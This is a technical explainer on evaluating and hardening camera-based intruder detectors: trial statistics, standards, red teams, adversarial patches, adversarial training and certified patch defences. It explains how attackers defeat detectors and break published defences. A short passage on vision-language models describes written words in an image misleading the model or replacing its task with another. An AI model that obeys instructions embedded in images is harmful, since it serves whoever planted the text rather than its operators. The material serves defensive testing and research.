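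Lohani and colleagues also criticise the treatment of late alarms, which the official rule counts as false even if the intruder is still in view. Suppose a system raises an alarm two seconds after each intruder appears, and again at 12 and 20 seconds. It detects every intruder and never raises an alarm without one in view, but only a third of its alarms count as real. Its score for live use is 0.45, below the 0.7 required even to apply for a trial. The Home Office did tell manufacturers that systems should not keep raising alarms during an intrusion, so manufacturers could avoid the penalty by suppressing repeats. The YOLOv2 system did not suppress them. It kept losing people and finding them again, and scored poorly on precision under the official rule, although in one camera view it never raised an alarm without an intruder present.

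Lohani and colleagues propose a different rule, which ignores late alarms as long as the intruder is still there. They had a stake in the comparison because the other system was their own, and it did better than the YOLOv2 system at short time limits. But their system also had trouble with intruders who were not upright, especially far from the camera, so their evidence on posture does not simply favour their own design.

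i-LIDS also has only two views of the sterile zone, with similar settings, and only people as intruders. The Home Office asked manufacturers to tune a separate channel of their system for each view, so the trial measured how well a system worked on views it had been tuned for, not how well it would work at a buyer's site. The quality of a buyer's video could also differ from that of the trial's. *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video* (Mahendrarajah, 2011) tested compressed clips on a system that had passed the trial with uncompressed video. In these preliminary tests, the system took longer to raise an alarm as compression increased.

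### The 2026 international standard

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets worldwide standards for electrical equipment, published *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (IEC 62676-6) in February 2026. The standard covers test methods and a grading system for products that analyse security video. It separates core capabilities, such as classifying an object or detecting that it has stopped, from complex ones, such as detecting loitering or an intrusion across a perimeter. Testers can also set a "degree of difficulty", which describes the conditions in which the system has to work.

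The European version, published in Slovenia as SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), adopts the text unchanged. Countries in the European standards bodies have until 30 April 2027 to publish it as a national standard and until 30 April 2029 to withdraw conflicting ones. The annex on difficulty has headings for indoor and outdoor scenes, night, cloud, camera shake and obscured targets. These cover many of the changes of site and weather that harm detectors, and the heading for obscured targets is useful for testing whether detectors find intruders behind walls or bushes.

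That annex has no heading for how an intruder moves or for deliberate disguise. Another annex includes the i-LIDS sterile zone as an example, which testers may follow but do not have to. A buyer who cares about crawling intruders should therefore ask which movements a graded product was tested on and how it did on each. CPNI, the British agency that funded i-LIDS, says on its page *Perimeter Intruder Detection* that manufacturers normally design perimeter alarms for a specific scenario. Approval in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how an alarm will perform in another.

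### How many trials a claim needs

If a detector's true detection rate is p, the chance that it detects n independent intruders without a miss is pⁿ. For a rate of 90% and 29 trials, that chance is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A detector with a true rate of 90% or less would therefore seldom get through 29 trials without a miss. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which a perfect result would have exactly a 5% chance:

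pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

With 29 trials the bound is 90.2%, and with 59 it is 95.0%. Sandia's notes round the 29 trials up to 30. If the tester accepts a miss or two, reaching the same bound takes more trials.

| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

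A detector with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing the short test, which requires 29 trials without a miss, so the test will usually fail to show that its rate is above 90%. Allowing up to two misses in 61 trials raises the chance of passing to 41%. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a detector is bad, and a manufacturer confident in its product has a reason to pay for more trials.

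The tester has to decide before starting how many trials to run and how many misses to allow. If a supplier with a 90% detector runs the 29-trial test ten times and shows the buyer only the best result, the chance of at least one perfect run is 38%, compared with 4.7% for a single run. A supplier who changes the detector after a miss also has to restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a different detector.

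The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely quite true. If ten actors each cross the zone three times in the same clothes and light, the detector may find a given actor either every time or never. Then the 30 crossings count as only ten trials, and a perfect result supports a detection rate of at least 74%. Varying the actors, clothes, days and starting points makes each crossing more informative.

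The same reasoning gives an upper bound when a detector misses everyone. In the Marines' trial, the system detected none of eight. If p is the probability of detecting each person, the chance of missing all eight is (1 − p)⁸, which falls to 5% at p = 31%, so the detection rate for approaches like theirs was probably below about 31%. But some of the Marines moved in pairs, and two people under one box give a detector only one chance to detect them. Counting each known pair as a single trial leaves six trials and raises the bound to 39%. The cardboard box was tried only once, which gives a bound of 95%, so the result shows that the trick can work but gives almost no information about how often it does.

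### Reporting each approach separately

The public i-LIDS test video has 216 intrusions across its two views. If a system detected all of them, testers could claim with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 98.6% for that mixture of intruders. If the nine kinds of movement were equally common, there would be 24 intrusions of each kind, and testers could claim only 88% for any one of them. Dividing the intrusions further, by the three distances and two camera views, would leave four in each group and lower the figure to 47%. Dividing them again by four times of day would leave one in each group and lower it to 5%.

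These bounds treat each group as if nothing were known about the others. In practice, a detector that finds crawlers at dawn and at noon will probably find them in the afternoon, so testers can combine some conditions. But they have to judge which conditions are similar enough, and an intruder will look for a case where they judged wrongly. Each type of movement needs its own figures because the intruder chooses how to move. Showing a 90% detection rate separately for all nine movements takes 9 × 29, or 261, trials without a miss.

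Computer-generated scenes can help testers decide which live trials to run. *Video analytics evaluation* (Gorodnichy, Laganiere and Macrini, 2014) describes Canadian government tests that used a video game engine to build a virtual train station and street. The testers could replace one person with another who followed the same path, or change only the lighting or the crowd. Because everything else stayed the same, any new failure came from that change. Such scenes can show that crawling at dusk is a likely weak spot, but measuring the detection rate at a real fence still requires people to crawl there.

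Face-recognition testers already report attacks in this way. Someone who wants to pass as another person can hold a printed photograph, a phone screen or a mask in front of the camera, and many systems include software to detect such fakes. The international standard for testing it, ISO/IEC 30107-3, counts errors separately for each "species" of fake, meaning fakes that people make by the same method. For species s, the error rate is

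(fakes of species s that the system accepts as genuine) / (fakes of species s that testers present)

The standard does not let testers hide a bad result for one species in an average over all species, as an average over walkers and crawlers can hide a bad result for crawlers. If software rejects all of 900 printed photographs but accepts 60 of 100 silicone masks, its error rate is 6% over all 1,000 but 60% for masks.

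NIST followed this practice in a large evaluation of such software published in 2023, and found that an algorithm's accuracy could vary widely from one kind of fake to another. The US Department of Homeland Security has also tested commercial products against several kinds. Such trials also report the share of genuine users whom the software mistakes for fakes, because a system could stop every mask by rejecting everyone. A report on a fence detector could use the same format, with one row for each kind of approach and the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The buyer should look first at the kind of approach that the detector handles worst.

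### Red teams

A test list contains only approaches somebody has already thought of. A red team, a group assigned to defeat the system, can invent others and change its plan after each attempt. If crouching behind a bush lowers a detector's confidence, the team can try a larger bush next. The Marines' game was a simple red-team exercise, and in one day it revealed failures that six days of ordinary walking had not.

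Because of this freedom, if a red team tries 20 approaches once each and one succeeds, that does not mean the detector misses 5% of intruders. Real intruders won't choose at random from the team's 20 ideas. The team should repeat the successful approach in new trials and exclude the original success from the count. If the detector then finds three of 20 people using that approach, its detection rate for the approach is probably below 34%. Testers can add the approach to the permanent test list and check every later version of the detector against it.

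A red team's failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the detector may be good or the team may have lacked time, imagination or knowledge of the system. A useful report therefore states how long the team worked, what its members knew and which approaches they tried. Giving the team a copy of the detector makes the test stricter, because the team can search for weaknesses on a computer before trying anything at the fence.

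The US government has funded both testing tools and red teams. In 2019, DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which funded research into defences and ways of testing them. Its researchers released Armory, software for running attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, and supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of standard attacks. They also released APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The patches were meant to make a detector report objects that were not there, so they test for false alarms rather than missed intruders. The patches sometimes worked, even against models other than those used to design them, but the researchers found it very hard to make a pattern work reliably in uncontrolled surroundings. This agrees with the other trials of printed patterns.

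A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on people and exercises. It aims to build a model red team that can attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones under operational conditions, using methods that may include physical, electronic and cyber attacks. Such an attack is closer to real use than a test on stored images, because it has to work against a real sensor on a moving vehicle.

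The Pentagon's AI office also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which produces open-source software for testing models that classify images or detect objects. One tool simulates changes in the camera and the scene, another applies computed attacks, and others check datasets for gaps. A common interface lets testers run the same checks on different models, which makes it easier to repeat a test after every update. The software can only run checks that somebody has already written.

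These programmes have mostly published software, datasets and laboratory experiments, from which outsiders can't learn how often a drone or sensor in military service misses a disguised target. Secrecy makes sense because an opponent could use a list of the approaches that work. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the red teams found serious weaknesses or whether the developers fixed them. As a compromise, the programmes could publish how many approaches a red team tried, how many succeeded and how many still succeeded after the repairs, without describing the approaches.

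The EU's AI Act will make this kind of testing harder to avoid for some civilian systems. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. The article sets no detection rate or number of trials. The duties for high-risk systems were delayed and apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act excludes purely military systems, and a camera that only detects people at a warehouse fence may not count as high-risk.

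### The approach that nobody thought of

People who knew the subject well chose the nine movements in i-LIDS. The list includes some that few burglars would try, such as rolling like a log, but not somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box or walking behind a fir tree. Passing every i-LIDS trial would therefore not have shown how a system would respond to the Marines.

Testers can estimate how incomplete their list is. Suppose they ask 40 volunteers to invent one way each to reach a fence, and 12 of the ideas come up only once. Using a statistical rule by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, they can estimate the chance that the next volunteer will bring an unlisted idea by dividing the number of ideas seen once by the number of volunteers. Here that is 12/40, or 30%, so the testers should keep asking. If only one idea had come up once, the estimate would be 2.5%, and more volunteers of the same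 kind would add little.

The estimate holds only for people like the volunteers. Forty office workers may run out of new ideas without thinking of ones that a climber, a stage magician or a Marine would find obvious, and none of them has the weeks that a determined intruder might spend watching the site. The rule also doesn't identify the missing ideas, so testers can't stage them or add them to the training data.

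## Training detectors to withstand change and attack

Once a red team has found a way to evade the detector, the developers have to change the detector to prevent it. They can collect more varied footage, alter or generate training images, start from a large model already trained on other data, or train the detector on attacks computed against it. The first three mainly help with unfamiliar conditions and postures, and the last mainly helps with computed patterns.

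### More varied footage

A few new examples can change what a detector learns. In the earlier training example, a parameter change lowered the loss by 0.02 for each of 99 walkers and raised it by 1 for the only crawler, so it lowered the total loss and counted as an improvement. With two crawlers among the 100 people, the same change would raise the total loss by 0.04 (2 × 1 − 98 × 0.02), so training would not keep it.

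To break a shortcut, developers need more varied images rather than more of the same. In the gravel-road example, the ground matched the label in 95% of images, and a vehicle with a visible outline scored only 0.17 on grass. Filming twice as long at the same site would not help, because the ground would still match in 95% of images. If the contractor instead filmed the same number of images at a second site, where the ground was unrelated to whether a vehicle was present, the ground would match the label in 72.5% of all images. Grass would then count only 2.6 to 1 against a vehicle, while the outline would still count 4 to 1 in favour. The score would rise to 0.60, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a large network can learn to recognise the first site and keep using the gravel there.

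With Lenhard's drone detectors, training on varied footage helped more at a new site than training on footage from the cameras in use there. The main drawback is the labour of filming and labelling every new condition. Some conditions, such as a disguise that has only just appeared, are also hard to film.

### Altered and synthetic images

Developers can also make new examples out of old ones. The simplest method, data augmentation, applies random changes such as mirroring, darkening or blurring, and keeps the label. If t is a random change and E the average over such changes, training now minimises

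(1/N) × Σ E[L(f_θ(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

Training data can also be synthetic, with computer graphics or an image generator producing all or part of a scene. The software records where it places each person, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. A program with nine postures, six kinds of weather and ten distances can produce 540 combinations, including some that might take months to film, such as a person crawling in snow at 80 metres.

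But the average covers only the changes that the designers put into the program. If somersaulting is not one of the nine postures, generating more images will not add it.

Stein's artificial foliage raised mAP by 20.1 points on vehicles under real foliage, a condition the team had planned for, while Alcorn's retraining on strange poses helped little with objects it had not covered. Some developers handle fog by removing it from the image instead of adding it to the training data. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several detectors that learn to remove haze and find objects at the same time.

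Synthetic images can also create a shortcut. If every rendered scene contains a person and every empty scene is a real photograph, the smooth look of computer graphics predicts the label "person", just as gravel predicted a vehicle. Rendering empty scenes as well removes this cue.

### Large pre-trained models

Developers usually build a detector from a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from an image, already trained to name objects in a large photo collection. They then train the whole detector on images with boxes drawn around the objects. Vision-language models extend this pretraining to images paired with text. The best-known type, CLIP, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar than those for mismatched pairs. An operator can then search for something by describing it in words,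 such as "a person crawling", without collecting labelled examples of it.

Vision-language models have seen far more postures and scenes than any security firm could film, but the benefit varies greatly between models. When Ollikka and colleagues tested them on rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 93% less accuracy than the ordinary vision networks did. GPT-4o lost about half as much as those networks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much as they did. The test did not involve finding a distant person in fog, so a buyer would still have to test each model at the site.

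Ordinary pre-training gives little protection against computed attacks. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked a Faster R-CNN detector whose backbone had been pre-trained in the normal way. Changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps cut the detector's average precision (AP), averaged over 20 kinds of object, from 80.4 to 0.1. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for older detectors also affected classifiers built on transformers, the newer design behind most large models, although only in digital tests.

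### Words in the scene

Because vision-language models learn from captions, they also learn that written words in a picture often name what it shows. This cue is useful for signs, packets and book covers, but it can override an object's appearance. As *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts, Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP would classify an object as whatever was handwritten on a label attached to it.

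A small change in similarity can change a CLIP-type model's answer. These models compare the list of numbers representing a picture with the list for each possible name, multiply the similarities by a large factor such as 100, and convert the results to probabilities. If a picture of a mug has a similarity of 0.27 to "mug" and 0.22 to "clock", a factor of 100 gives odds of e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, in favour of "mug". If somebody writes "clock" on the mug and the similarity to "clock" rises to 0.29, the probability of "mug" drops from 99% to 12%.

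*Not What You Asked For* reports that a benchmark called SCAM measured an average accuracy drop of 26% across 99 vision-language models. The paper also reports that the weakness persists across model sizes, so a buyer can't avoid it just by choosing a bigger model. Other researchers have used a language model to plan text that fits naturally into a scene, and this text misled leading models, including in physical tests. A model that answers questions about footage may also treat text in the picture as an instruction. *QuISE* (2026) cites an attack in which words in an image replaced the model's task with a different one.

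Ordinary writing on streets can also cause such errors by accident. A conventional person detector isn't trained to connect words with objects in this way, though it can learn to use stray characters as shortcuts, as Lenhard's thermal detectors seem to have done. Running one alongside the vision-language model, and letting either raise an alarm, limits the damage from misleading text. The vision-language model itself can also be repaired. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies the parts of CLIP that mainly carry the meaning of written words, and reports that simple changes to them substantially improve its resistance to such text without retraining.

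### Training against the worst change

Data augmentation averages over random changes, but an attacker looks for the worst one. In adversarial training, the program looks for it too, and trains the detector on the result. It minimises

(1/N) × Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where the maximum is over every change δ in an allowed set. The inner part is the attacker's search, and the outer part is ordinary training.

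In the example of the pattern with 10,000 cells, each cell could lower the person's raw score by 0.0005, so together they took it from 2 to −3. Suppose adversarial training reduces the effect of each cell to 0.0001. The worst pattern can then lower the score by only 1. But the fine details that the detector now mostly ignores were also weak evidence of a person, so the score without a pattern might drop to 1.5. The wearer's worst score is then 0.5, or a confidence of 0.62, and the detector finds them at a confidence threshold of 0.5. It is also less confident about someone in ordinary clothes, who now gets 0.82 instead of 0.88.

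*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group as the backbone study, applied this to detectors and tested them on people. In each round, the program adds the current pixel changes, which start at zero, to a batch of photographs, runs the detector and computes the loss. A single backward calculation then shows how every parameter and every pixel affects the loss. The program shifts the parameters to lower the loss and the pixel changes to raise it. It caps the pixel changes at 4 of 255 brightness steps across the whole image and 64 within a patch.

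To choose where the patches go, the program picks a random square on an object, divides it into 64 parts and keeps the 32 where changes affect the loss most. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also learns from objects without patches. The program repeats the round several times on the same photographs before moving to the next batch, so that the patches and the detector develop together.

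The search in each training round is short and does not find the worst possible change, so a more thorough attacker may still find a worse one.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

Li and colleagues attacked each trained detector with patterns computed against that detector. The table's figures are AP for people on a scale of 0 to 100, not detection rates. "Small changes" means that training altered every pixel slightly but used no patches.

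| Training of Faster R-CNN | No pattern | Square by Thys and colleagues | Texture by Hu and colleagues | Later camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small changes | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Small changes and patches (PBCAT) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered AP on ordinary photographs by less than one point. On a second test set of computer-generated people, it raised AP on images without a pattern from 86.4 to 92.5.

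In other studies, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell much more. When Li, Chen and Hu applied an earlier form of adversarial training to Faster R-CNN, AP on these photographs fell from 80.4 to 60.0. When they started from an adversarially trained backbone, it fell only to 70.0, and AP under attack rose from 18.2 to 30.8. In *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), the AP of a different detector fell from 78.7 to 64.1 or 46.6, depending on a detail of the network's design. PBCAT's better result is probably due in part to its hardened backbone and to a test that involved only people, whereas these studies covered 20 kinds of object.

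Whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary intruders is worthwhile depends on how many intruders use a computed pattern. If AP points counted directly as detection rates, which is only roughly true, PBCAT would lose 0.8 points on ordinary intruders and gain 40.3 on those carrying the square. It would be the better choice if more than 2% of intruders carried one. The earlier method lost 20.4 points and gained 18.1, so it would be the better choice only if more than half of all intruders carried the square, a share that few sites come close to.

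PBCAT took 44 hours to train on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the version that used only small changes. For security cameras, the need for a hardened backbone is a bigger obstacle than training time. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO models because nobody had released hardened backbones for them, and training one from scratch was beyond the scope of their work.

A hardened model can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 image classifiers and found that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models than attacks computed on ordinary ones. Someone without access to a warehouse's detector could therefore compute an attack on a published hardened model instead. The result concerns classifiers and may not hold for detectors or printed patterns.

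### Changes outside the allowed set

PBCAT's training never included clothing textures, so the last two columns of the table show that protection can extend beyond the changes allowed in training. But the breadth of the training mattered a great deal. A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the square, slightly worse than an ordinary detector, and under 2 against each texture. Adding small changes to the whole image brought most of the improvement against the square. Choosing the parts of the patch with the most effect then raised the scores against the textures from about 20–25 to about 60.

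Simply enlarging the patches during training did not work. In a simplified version of the method, doubling their width lowered AP against the texture by Hu and colleagues from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy so much of the object that too little is left to learn from. The protection also depended on the detector. DN-DETR, a transformer-based model, reached an AP of 56.8 against the camouflage texture but only 16.8 against the one by Hu and colleagues.

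Lébé and colleagues tried to make protection less dependent on the attacks used in training. They built a detector in which most layers can't amplify a change to their input, so a small change to the image has a limited effect on the classification scores. Mathematicians describe such limits with a Lipschitz constant L:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

The double bars measure the overall size of a change, so a small L means a stable output. On road scenes, an attack designed to make objects vanish cut an ordinary detector's mAP from 79.8 to 32.7. The constrained version, which had never trained on attacks, fell only from 76.8 to 75.9. On a harder collection with 20 kinds of object, its mAP without an attack was 56.6, compared with 78.7 for the ordinary detector. It also took about twice as long to train. The attacks altered pixels all over the image, which an intruder at a fence can't do, so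 these results don't show how the detector would handle a shirt printed with a pattern meant to fool it.

None of these methods trains a detector to recognise a crawling person. Crawling changes thousands of pixels by far more than the limits allow, so no search within those limits would produce the resulting pattern. *TaFD* (2026), which concerns image models in general, argues that resisting tiny pixel changes conflicts with tolerating large changes of shape, because the two place different demands on a network. Operators concerned about both kinds of change therefore need training images of staged or synthetic postures as well as adversarial training, and have to test for each separately.

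### Defences that failed against informed attackers

Many other defences try to detect, blur or remove a pattern before it affects the detector. Their record is poor, because researchers often tested them against non-adaptive attacks, which take no account of the defence.

A defence can look strong only because it breaks the attacker's search. Suppose it rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both become 96. A search that relies on such small changes finds no direction to follow and stops, although a larger change could still fool the detector. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the search directions, then check the finished pattern with the rounding in place.

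In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences for image classifiers relied on this problem. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests, but often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences whose developers had all attempted such tests. They chose the 13 as instructive examples, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general, but it shows that developers have to design an attack for each defence rather than rely on a standard one.

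AARD, a defence for detectors, failed when Li, Chen and Hu re-tested it. Its developers had reported an average precision (AP) of 41.5 under attack. The new test used the developers' code and the same limit on pixel changes, but made the changes in smaller steps. AP fell to 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of a detector with no defence. AARD's component for recognising attacked images reacted only to large changes. Three years later, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still ranked what appears to be the same method, under the name RobustDet, above adversarial training, based on its published scores.

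### How researchers test defences now

Recent evaluations test many attacks and detectors under the same conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 types of patch computed against 11 detectors. In the main test, which did not adapt the patches to the defences, AP for detecting people averaged 31 without a defence and about 76 with each of the best three.

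Adaptive attacks by Zheng and colleagues substantially weakened most defences and easily bypassed one called SAC. PAD, one of the best three, held up well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to its large, complex model, which makes the attacker's calculations difficult. Athalye's findings are a reason for caution here, since a better calculation may succeed. PAD also needs about 32 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video, and in physical tests it often mistook people for patches.

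NAPGuard, another of the best three, helped much more in one type of test than in another. In the main test by Zheng and colleagues, it raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from 46 to 86. When the PBCAT team computed patches against the detector and NAPGuard together, AP was 47, compared with 37 without a defence. The two studies used different patches, which may explain part of the difference. None of the ten defences that the PBCAT team tested without adversarial training scored above 6 against either clothing texture.

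Good evaluations also include patterns the defence did not train on. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their larger collection of patches and tested them on two older designs they had left out. On one, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71, while Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18 to 22. More varied training data helped both defences, but Ad-YOLO's small gain could not have been predicted from SAC's result.

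Some newer defences use randomness so that the attacker can't know exactly which model will process a frame. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates ten slightly different detectors for each frame and combines their results. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers can still look for a pattern that works on average over many random versions, just as earlier searches averaged over many views. The team therefore also tested AdROD against attackers who knew everything about the system except the random numbers, and reports that AdROD did better than five other defences.

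Running all ten detectors cut the speed on a small vehicle computer from 67 frames a second to about five. A faster mode runs one detector and switches on the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This suits a car approaching a stop sign, because the detector will often find the sign before a patch takes effect. It would help a fence camera less, because the system would never track an intruder who evades the detector from the first frame, so the other detectors would not switch on.

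Most of these results come from stored images and one kind of camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that many apparent improvements vanish when the camera, distance or form of attack changes. To run the equivalent of an adaptive test on a fence camera, a red team would take the hardened detector, compute new patterns against it, and have people wear them at the site.

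## Guarantees against patches, and alarms for anything unfamiliar

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. A better search for attacks within those limits therefore cannot defeat it, whereas adaptive attacks defeated AARD and many other defences. For patches, the limits are usually the number of patches and their largest size. The best-known method runs the model many times, masking (blanking out) a different part of the image each time, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch.

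### Masks on a six-pixel picture

In a picture six pixels wide and one pixel high, an attacker who controls a patch of two neighbouring pixels can place it in five positions, from pixels 1–2 to pixels 5–6. Three masks, on pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, cover all five. In general, if the masks move in steps of s pixels and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. Here that is 2 + 2 − 1, or 3. On a six-by-six picture, the same three positions in each direction give nine square masks, which cover all 25 positions of a two-by-two patch.

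When a mask covers the whole patch, the classifier receives the same pixels whatever the attacker printed, so the patch cannot affect the answer. But the defender doesn't know which of the nine answers came from that mask. Suppose the picture shows a person, and the patch makes the classifier answer "empty" whenever any of it is visible. Eight masked pictures then give "empty" and one gives "person", so a majority vote would be wrong. Always trusting the one answer that differs would also be unsafe, because an attacker could design a patch that makes the classifier answer "dog" when a mask covers half of it.

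Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this with a second round of masks. The system takes each picture that gave a minority answer and adds the nine masks to it one at a time. If the first mask hid the patch, all nine new pictures are free of it and should give "person", so the system returns "person". If the first mask left part of the patch visible and produced "dog", one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back "person". The system then discards "dog" because the answers disagree.

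The proof requires the classifier to answer correctly on the clean picture under every pair of masks. Nine masks give 45 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. A test picture that passes all 45 checks is certified. One that fails a check may still survive every real attack, so the certified rate is a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

### Certified rates for naming images

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with 36 masks on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Without an attack, PatchCleanser classified about 84% of the images correctly, less than one percentage point below the same classifier without the defence. The table shows how the certified rate depends on what the attacker may use. Its last two rows come from a sample of 500 images.

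| Attacker's patch | Images certified |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% of the image | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% of the image | 59.0% |
| One square, 25% of the image | 20.5% |
| Any one rectangle up to 1% of the image | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% of the image each | 45.8% |

The number of possible answers also affects the certification rate. On a version of the collection with only ten kinds of object, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images against the 2% square. A classifier that only had to tell a person from an empty scene might therefore do better than the figures in the table.

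The extra runs made PatchCleanser slow, at 672 milliseconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images against the 2% square, because each mask had to be larger and hid more of the object. *PatchCURE* (2023) was a later attempt to balance computation, accuracy and certified rate.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified rate of 75.5% against the 2% square with a single round of masks. It places the masks so that six of them cover each possible patch. If the answers for the masked pictures disagree and one answer appears exactly six times, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the majority answer. The paper's four theorems concern the placement of the masks and do not show that this voting rule withstands an attacker who knows it. Suppose there are 30 masked pictures, and the six that hide the patch give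 "person". If one more also gives "person", perhaps because its mask hides most of the patch, the count is seven and the system returns the majority answer, which may be "empty". The 75.5% is not a guarantee until someone proves that the rule excludes such cases.

An operator also cannot tell from a certified rate on test images whether the current image is safe. A working system has no correct label to check against, so it can only test whether its answers for all the masked versions match its answer for the unmasked one. If an image would have passed this test before an attack, a successful attack always makes it fail, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer.

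*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by looking for one mask after which adding up to three more does not change the prediction. On ImageNet, it certified 35.1% of images under attack with a patch 16 pixels wide, where PatchCURE certified none. The extra checks could take a lot of computation, because 36 masks give 666 combinations of up to two masks but 66,711 of up to four.

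Even this certificate confirms only that a patch did not change the answer, not that the answer was right. If a classifier labels a crawling person as a dog and no mask changes that label, the system can certify "dog".

### From naming an image to finding a person

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masks to classifiers that label several objects in one image. A detector must also locate each object, and it may miss one person while still finding everything else. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a certified defence for detectors. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it blanks out first one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked images. It then runs an ordinary detector on these and the original.

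Suppose a person holds a patch in front of the chest and the detector finds nobody in the full image. The defence blanks out everything above a horizontal line at the waist, which removes the patch but leaves the legs, and the detector may then mark the legs as a person. This detection is enough to raise an alarm, so no vote is necessary. Unlike PatchCleanser, the defence can run without being given the size of the patch, because a line can separate either a large or a small patch from the rest of the body.

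The method would normally find each person many times, so it deletes a box from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker could try to exploit this by making the detector draw a false box that gets the real one deleted. But suppose the box from the masked image covers only the person's legs, which take up half of the person's true box. The false box would have to cover more than 60% of that half, or 30% of the person. It would then raise the alarm itself, as long as it carries the class "person", which the defence also requires.

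The table gives the share of objects that the defence is guaranteed to detect, regardless of what appears in one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are collections of photographs, with 20 and 80 kinds of object respectively. YOLOR and Swin are the two detectors the team protected.

| Position of the patch | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
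| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

The bottom row matters most for an intruder who wears or carries the patch. The team set the thresholds so that the detectors found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO without an attack, which means that most of the objects they normally find have no guarantee. Finding even a very small part of the object counts as success in these figures, which is reasonable for an alarm but too lenient for a system that has to follow someone. With two patches of half the size on the object, the certified rate was only 5.1% in a small test of 200 VOC images.

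These rates do not translate directly to a fence camera, because they are for patches sized as a share of the whole image. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square covering 1% is 144 pixels wide. It would completely hide a distant person 35 pixels tall, and no defence can find someone who is not visible. A patch that this person could hold would cover a few dozen pixels. A useful certificate for a fence would therefore limit the patch to a share of the body, such as a fifth. The proof is also stricter than necessary because it lets the attacker set every pixel in the patch to any value, which ink and distance prevent in practice.

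Adding the guarantee lowered the detector's AP on ordinary images by only about one point. The main drawback is the amount of computing required. With further optimisations, the defence processed 25 frames a second on eight graphics cards, which would be enough for about 25 cameras if a site checked one frame a second from each.

### Attacks outside the proof

Zheng and colleagues say certified defences are limited by strict assumptions about the attack, including the size and number of patches. For example, if an attacker wears a patterned shirt and trousers, any mask that hides all the clothing leaves little more than the head and hands, which may not be enough for the detector to find a person. If a mask leaves one trouser leg visible, the attacker still controls part of the detector's input, and the proof no longer applies.

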